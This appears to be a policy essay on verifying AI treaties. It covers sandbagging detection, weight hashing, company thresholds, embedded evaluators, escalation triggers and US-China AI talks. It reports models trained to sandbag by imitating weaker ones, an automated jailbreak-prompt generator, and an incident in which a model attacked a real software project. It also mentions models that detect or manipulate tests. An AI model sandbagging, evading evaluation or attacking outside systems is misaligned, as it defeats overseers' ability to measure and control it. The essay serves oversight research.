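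UK AISI tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in what it called an auditing game. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Tests based on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. A little further training restored the hidden performance, and a single correct example of the task was enough. But the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

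The method that worked best is also one of the hardest to put in a treaty. The verifier would need to train the other side's model, not just run it, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on how much improvement counted as evidence of deception. A sealed facility could in principle handle the training without revealing the model, but this would require more computing and more code for each side to inspect.

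### Is it still the same model?

Even if the tests went well, the verifier would still need to know that the developer was using the model it had tested. It could hash the weights during the test and later re-execute a sample of the developer's real queries to check that the answers came from those weights. This would expose a developer who submitted a weak model for testing and deployed a strong one.

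But a changed hash would not show whether the change to the model mattered. Developers update their models constantly, so testing would never end if every update required a full round of tests. If small updates were exempt, a developer could add a forbidden ability in small steps. The agreement would need a rule for how much further training is allowed before a retest.

Identical weights can also behave differently depending on the system they run in. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. That was the right way to measure what the model could do, but the results do not show what an ordinary customer would encounter. Testing with the safeguards on would have measured the safeguards as much as the model. Safeguards can fail, and in February 2026 UK AISI presented an automated method for generating prompts that defeated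 the best-defended systems it had tried.

Once somebody has a copy of a model's weights, the original developer's safeguards offer little protection. Developers of biological models sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never develops dangerous abilities. The institute reported in October 2026 that this worked in the openly downloadable protein models it assessed, but might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Testing such a model at release would therefore not cover the many versions that people could later make from it. Two recent open models also performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

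A seal on a file of model weights can maintain continuity of knowledge about the file, but not about what the model can do. An intact seal on a container of uranium means that last year's measurement still holds. Sealed weights will also be unchanged after a year, but in the meantime people may have found better prompts, connected the model to new tools or given it more computing time for each task, all of which can raise its measured capability.

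Timing is a further difficulty. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most severe risks, because companies use new models internally long before releasing them. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Its main example, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development than any final test.

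### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Leading developers already use capabilities as triggers in their safety frameworks, which define dangerous levels of ability and commit the company to certain protections once a model reaches them. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction has been a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry similarly covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

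The developer normally decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and the evidence can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, found that the company's assessment of its model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a survey of the developer's own employees as a measurement, even though those staff knew the model better than any outsider and no standard test measures the ability to do AI research very well.

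Since tests are occasional and imperfect, a careful company acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests meant to give notice before the next round of testing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also reflects improvements in method) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation.

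The margin should cover both the growth in capability between tests and any capability the tests miss. UK AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, and found it doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months and the company tests every six, the length could grow by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, between tests. The company would then have to act when the model reached about a third of the dangerous length. If better elicitation could also double the measured length, the company would have to act at about a sixth. A margin that wide would trigger action on many harmless models, but a narrower one carries an unknown chance of acting too late. Measurement alone cannot determine the right margin while no one knows how far better elicitation would raise the measured length.

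### When a developer cannot rule it out

Companies have sometimes applied stricter safeguards without determining whether a model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had needed, including tighter security for the weights and filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. That July, OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause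 severe harm.

A rule that requires extra protections unless the developer can produce evidence that its model is safe resembles the clause under which the IAEA's Board can report a state because the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. In both cases, somebody must act under uncertainty because waiting for proof would take too long. The rule also gives developers an incentive to produce evidence of safety, since they need it to avoid the extra protections.

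But the uncertainty has a different cause in each case. When the IAEA cannot verify a state's material, it is usually because inspectors lacked access to something, and the state could normally resolve the doubt by letting them in. Anthropic had complete access to Opus 4 and still could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Better science might reduce that uncertainty, but cooperation alone would not. If a treaty treated "cannot rule out" as a sign of bad faith, honest developers of powerful models would be accused along with dishonest ones and would have no obvious way to clear themselves.

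The consequences also differ. The IAEA Board judges a state, and its finding can lead to referral to the Security Council, whereas an AI company judges itself and responds by adding safeguards to its own product. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for such precautions but a poor one for an accusation. The company also decides what evidence would rule out a capability, and competition gives it a reason to set a standard it can meet.

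### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent testers can reduce reliance on a company's judgement of itself, and their access improved considerably in 2026. For a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls employee-like access. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,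 2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive details.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In the spring pilot, METR had reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, but the difference fits the expected trade-off between transparency and security, in which evaluators can share less of their evidence as they get closer to valuable secrets. Access to the redacted evidence did not settle what it meant, because much of it had several plausible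 interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about them too.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

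Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The restriction on talking to employees is still serious, because an unplanned conversation is one of the few ways to learn about something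 nobody thought to include in the scope.

As models for checks between states, both programmes share a basic weakness. The company invites the evaluators, agrees on what they will examine and decides which details they must leave out. A nuclear inspector's rights come from a treaty, and the inspected state does not edit the report to the Board. The companies also have reasons to want evaluators to find faults, since undetected faults could harm their customers, whereas a government hiding a military model would want inspectors to find nothing.

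Choosing the evaluators would be difficult too. An American team may be acceptable in San Francisco, but China would treat its members as spies, and the United States would treat a Chinese team the same way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees the difficulty of finding an auditor all parties trust as a reason to build the checks into hardware instead. Hardware could protect secrets during a test, but it cannot choose the test, detect that a model has recognised it as a test, or judge whether the testers tried hard enough. Those tasks would still require skilled people with deep access to the model, which is the kind of access a rival state would be least willing to give.

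The disclosure terms in the 2026 agreements would transfer well to an international regime. METR can disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the redacted material, and Apollo can publish the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly report how much access they received. With such a report on an AI model, a government would at least know whether a finding of no dangerous capability came from months of work with full access or from a few days with a restricted copy.

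## What should trigger escalation over AI, and who would act?

A government that receives a worrying report about a rival's AI has to decide how to respond before anyone knows whether the rival has broken an agreement. Early evidence will usually be ambiguous, such as an odd test result, a rumour from an employee or an unexplained meter reading. For such cases, Baker and colleagues list five responses of increasing severity. A verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, or demand that the operator switch off its chips. Finally, the parties could impose part of a penalty.

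### A meter that reads too high

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company declares a cluster of 100,000 chips and says it uses them only to answer customers' requests. The declared work should draw 70 megawatts, but the meter shows 80. The extra 10 megawatts could power roughly 10,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, a hidden training run on those chips would reach the limit in 29 days.

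The verifier first asks the operator for clarification. Hot weather may have made the cooling system work harder, the meter may be faulty, or the software may be less efficient than the company declared. Cooling records, a recalibrated meter and the cluster's job schedule could settle the matter within days. A false alarm takes little more than staff time, so the verifier can tolerate many of them. However, a guilty operator would learn from the request that the verifier has noticed the discrepancy.

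If the explanation does not fit, the verifier can begin a focused investigation, with sensors on individual rows of machines, more interviews and more re-runs of recorded answers. The re-runs cover only recorded work, but power readings from each row would show where the excess is. The excess might come from faulty chips repeating failed jobs, or from ordinary servers that the company forgot to declare. A false alarm at this stage disrupts the business and ties up inspectors. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in that disruption, because it gives operators a reason to avoid careless discrepancies.

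Suppose the excess comes from one hall, where the company says it is testing an unreleased product. The work may be permitted but secret. To find out, the verifier could ask for more detailed compliance test results than a pass or fail, or ask for people to read the code. Baker and colleagues would have the company's own employees read it first, and the verifier's inspectors only if necessary. Reading the code and checking that it matches what the machines ran could settle the question. But even if the alarm is false, the disclosure may do permanent damage, since a few kilobytes can be enough to reveal an algorithm. A rival that wanted the algorithm would have a reason to exaggerate the discrepancy.

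The verifier could also demand a precautionary pause, since there might still be an innocent explanation, such as an intruder using the chips without the company's knowledge. With the machines off, inspectors could look for a partly trained model on the drives and trace who had started the job. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their cost estimates. At that price, switching off all 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and customers would lose the service, while switching off only the suspicious 10,000 would cost about $480,000. Either pause would stop a violation on those chips, but the operator might already have copied the unfinished model to another site.

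If the evidence is still inconclusive, the parties could apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability. For example, they might reduce the number of chips the company may run that year. Baker and colleagues want to deter states from splitting a large violation into several ambiguous ones. If each of ten unexplained episodes supplied a tenth of a forbidden run, a rule that punished only proven violations might never apply. But the gap could still be due to bad bookkeeping, and proving that might require missing records or a witness. A state punished for poor records may decide to leave the agreement.

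A pause should normally come late, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one cluster in 1,000 hides a forbidden run, and the meter check flags 90% of those clusters and 1% of the honest ones. After an alarm, the chance of a violation is only about 8%. Suppose also that honest operators can explain the excess 90% of the time and violators 50% of the time. If the explanation fails, the chance rises to 31%. If a focused investigation then fails to clear the site, which happens to 80% of the remaining violators and 10% of the remaining honest operators, the chance rises to 78%. Waiting for the investigation instead of ordering a pause at the first alarm would therefore reduce the share of mistaken pauses from 11 in 12 to about one in five.

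Waiting uses up the 29 days, however. Even if the alarm sounds on the day the run begins, only two weeks are left if the company has five days to answer and the investigation takes ten. The agreement would need to set these deadlines in advance.

### Which events should count?

An unexplained meter reading is only one of the events that could start this process:

| Trigger | Clarity | Speed | Room for dispute |
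|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained compute | A number, but with a disputed margin of error | Hours or days, with continuous monitoring | Large: cooling, failed jobs or poor records could explain it |
| Refused access | High, if the agreement says who may enter, where and when | As fast as the deadline | Small: mainly safety and secrecy |
| Dangerous evaluation result | Depends on the test and the testers | Days or weeks, once there is a model to test | Large: whether the test measures real danger |
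| Serious incident | The harm may be obvious, the cause less so | Immediate, but often after the damage | Large: who was responsible and whether they meant it |
| Whistleblower report | Varies | Unpredictable, though possibly before a run finishes | Large until somebody confirms it |

Refused access is the best candidate for automatic escalation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume it hides a more serious one. But AI verifiers may depend on equipment instead of visits, and an operator can say that a sensor was disconnected by accident. A sensible rule would treat the disconnection like a broken seal on a uranium container, which calls for a new check. Only refusing that check would be a violation.

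A dangerous evaluation result should trigger precautions without an accusation. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has not necessarily broken any rule, and developers would test less if honest testing led to penalties. China and the United States both have some basis for a shared rule. China's Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of model weights and loss-of-control events. A treaty could borrow that definition, although a foreign government could not learn who was to blame from a company's report to its own authorities.

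Whistleblowers may be the only source of information about a hidden project, but rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when somebody can confirm the allegation independently. An unconfirmed report should therefore trigger an investigation, not a pause. A report is more convincing when it agrees with other evidence. In the example above, the chance of a violation after the meter alarm was 8%. An independent whistleblower report that was ten times as likely at a site in violation as at a compliant one would raise that to 47%.

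### Agreeing when to brake

All these triggers except a bad test result respond to possible cheating or to harm. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes triggers that would apply even if everybody had kept the rules. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, previously chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. In the September 2026 proposal, Wagman assumes that Washington and Beijing will not agree on military use, surveillance or censorship, but that neither gains from losing control of its AI systems or from helping somebody carry out a catastrophic biological or cyber attack.

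The two governments would agree on warning signs in advance. Wagman's examples are rapid growth in the AI research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what the systems are doing. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps before they reached it. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as cheating was likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, that compliance made strategic sense.

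Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a similar early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line. In its version, developers would have to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the line.

Governments should find it easier to accept a rule before they know whose company will trigger it. But Wagman's warning signs would need numerical thresholds, and most of the signs are visible only from inside a company. Even with employee-like access to Anthropic, METR could not determine how to interpret much of its evidence on how far AI was speeding up research. Outsiders can see some of the growth in computing, but an "unusual" increase is hard to define when global capacity doubles every seven months. Someone would also have to judge what counts as "faster than safeguards can keep up", and the proposal does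 not specify who would decide when the US and China disagree.

### A treaty that has been drafted

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* listed monitoring advanced hardware among its aims. A proposal summarised in *new ai safety treaty paper out* would require audits of models above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones.

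*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. A technical body would do the monitoring, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

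A party with credible information about a suspicious site may request a challenge inspection. The Council can ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. Once it approves, the accused country must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year. Retaliation against a whistleblower is itself a violation, handled through the agreement's separate dispute procedure.

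The access deadline is much shorter than the five days possible under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled these inspections. Under the Convention, only a large majority can stop an inspection, and the accused has no vote, but the drafters replaced this rule with a requirement for consensus. The Council has only two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious weakness because they are the countries most capable of running a large secret project.

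The rule for declared clusters is stronger. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot provide sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must switch them off without waiting for a Council vote, and the body verifies that they stay off. After the high meter reading, the chips could therefore stay off until the company had explained the excess. This speed might be necessary, because at the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the 10,000 suspicious chips could finish a forbidden run in under three days. But the technical body would face great pressure not to use this power, because many first alarms are likely to be false.

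Under the draft, the United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learns. If one blocked an inspection, the other would still have the evidence and could decide for itself whether to stay in the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

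### Why a response might fail

Governments may act too slowly to stop a forbidden training run, which could be over in a month. The IAEA's Board took 51 days to act on North Korea's refusal and almost 15 months to report its second finding on Iran. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can usually detect violations faster by checking more often, at roughly proportional cost, but that saving a few hours matters little if political deliberation takes days. The better remedy is to set deadlines and early responses in the treaty, so that officials only have to apply them. Chips that can run only approved work would in theory prevent the violation altogether. But whoever controlled such chips could also shut down part of another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

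A late response may also achieve little. The IAEA can ask a state to return nuclear material, but a state that hands over a model can keep a copy. Governments could still limit large-scale use of the model by monitoring large computing clusters, but not small-scale use. Because a cheat can keep the model, deterrence requires a larger penalty. If a verifier has a 20% chance of catching a hidden project and the cheat keeps the model even when caught, the penalty must be more than five times the model's value. If other states could take the model away in time, a penalty of more than four times its value would be enough. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would help more than recovering the model, since a penalty of just over twice the model's value would then deter a cheat who kept it.

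It may be unclear who is responsible. Companies train most of the leading models, but only states can be parties to a treaty. In the July 2026 incident, a British government institute was testing an American company's model when the model attacked a real software project. A state could also say that a company had acted without its knowledge, or blame thieves who had stolen the weights. A treaty can solve part of this problem in advance. The MIRI draft covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to do forbidden research on chips in a third, and it makes each state responsible for preventing the part that happens within its jurisdiction. That removes an excuse, but each state still needs control over its companies. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's accord with AI developers leaves them free to define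 their own oversight. A government that relied on such an accord would have trouble making promises to another government about how its companies would behave.

The strongest powers would probably judge their own compliance. If the accused state could not vote on the draft treaty's two-member Council, its accuser would decide alone. Adding members, which the draft allows, would help, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let a group of smaller states shut down its data centres. The two could instead judge each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but this would work only while both wanted to keep the agreement.

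Penalties may not be credible either. Cutting off chip exports is an obvious American penalty for Chinese cheating, but the United States already restricts them for other reasons. It tightened the limits just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A penalty already in force gives a state little reason to comply with a new agreement. Washington could relax the controls in exchange for verification and restore them after a violation, much as snapback restored the sanctions on Iran. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how exported chips are used could replace some blanket bans. However, China would keep the chips already delivered, and it would want a comparable penalty for American violations.

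### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China began discussing AI incidents in autumn 2026 without any of this machinery. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The alerts would cover AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks.

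President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains two commitments on AI. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, contains the same commitments but calls the subject AI, while the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

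Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) found it equally unclear in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

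Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

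Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this understanding would work.

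The AI commitments that the two governments published in September consist of a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government decides what to report and the other has no right to check it, so the channel does not provide verification. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and attacked American computers, a prompt warning could help Washington recognise the attack as an accident and avoid retaliating. But the Chinese government could send the same warning if it had ordered the attack. The channel would also not reveal a secret training run that caused no incident.

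The two governments could still use the channel to ask each other for clarification if they defined what counts as an incident and promised to answer questions within a fixed time. To investigate a doubtful answer, they would also need declarations to compare it with and a right of access, and the September commitments include neither.
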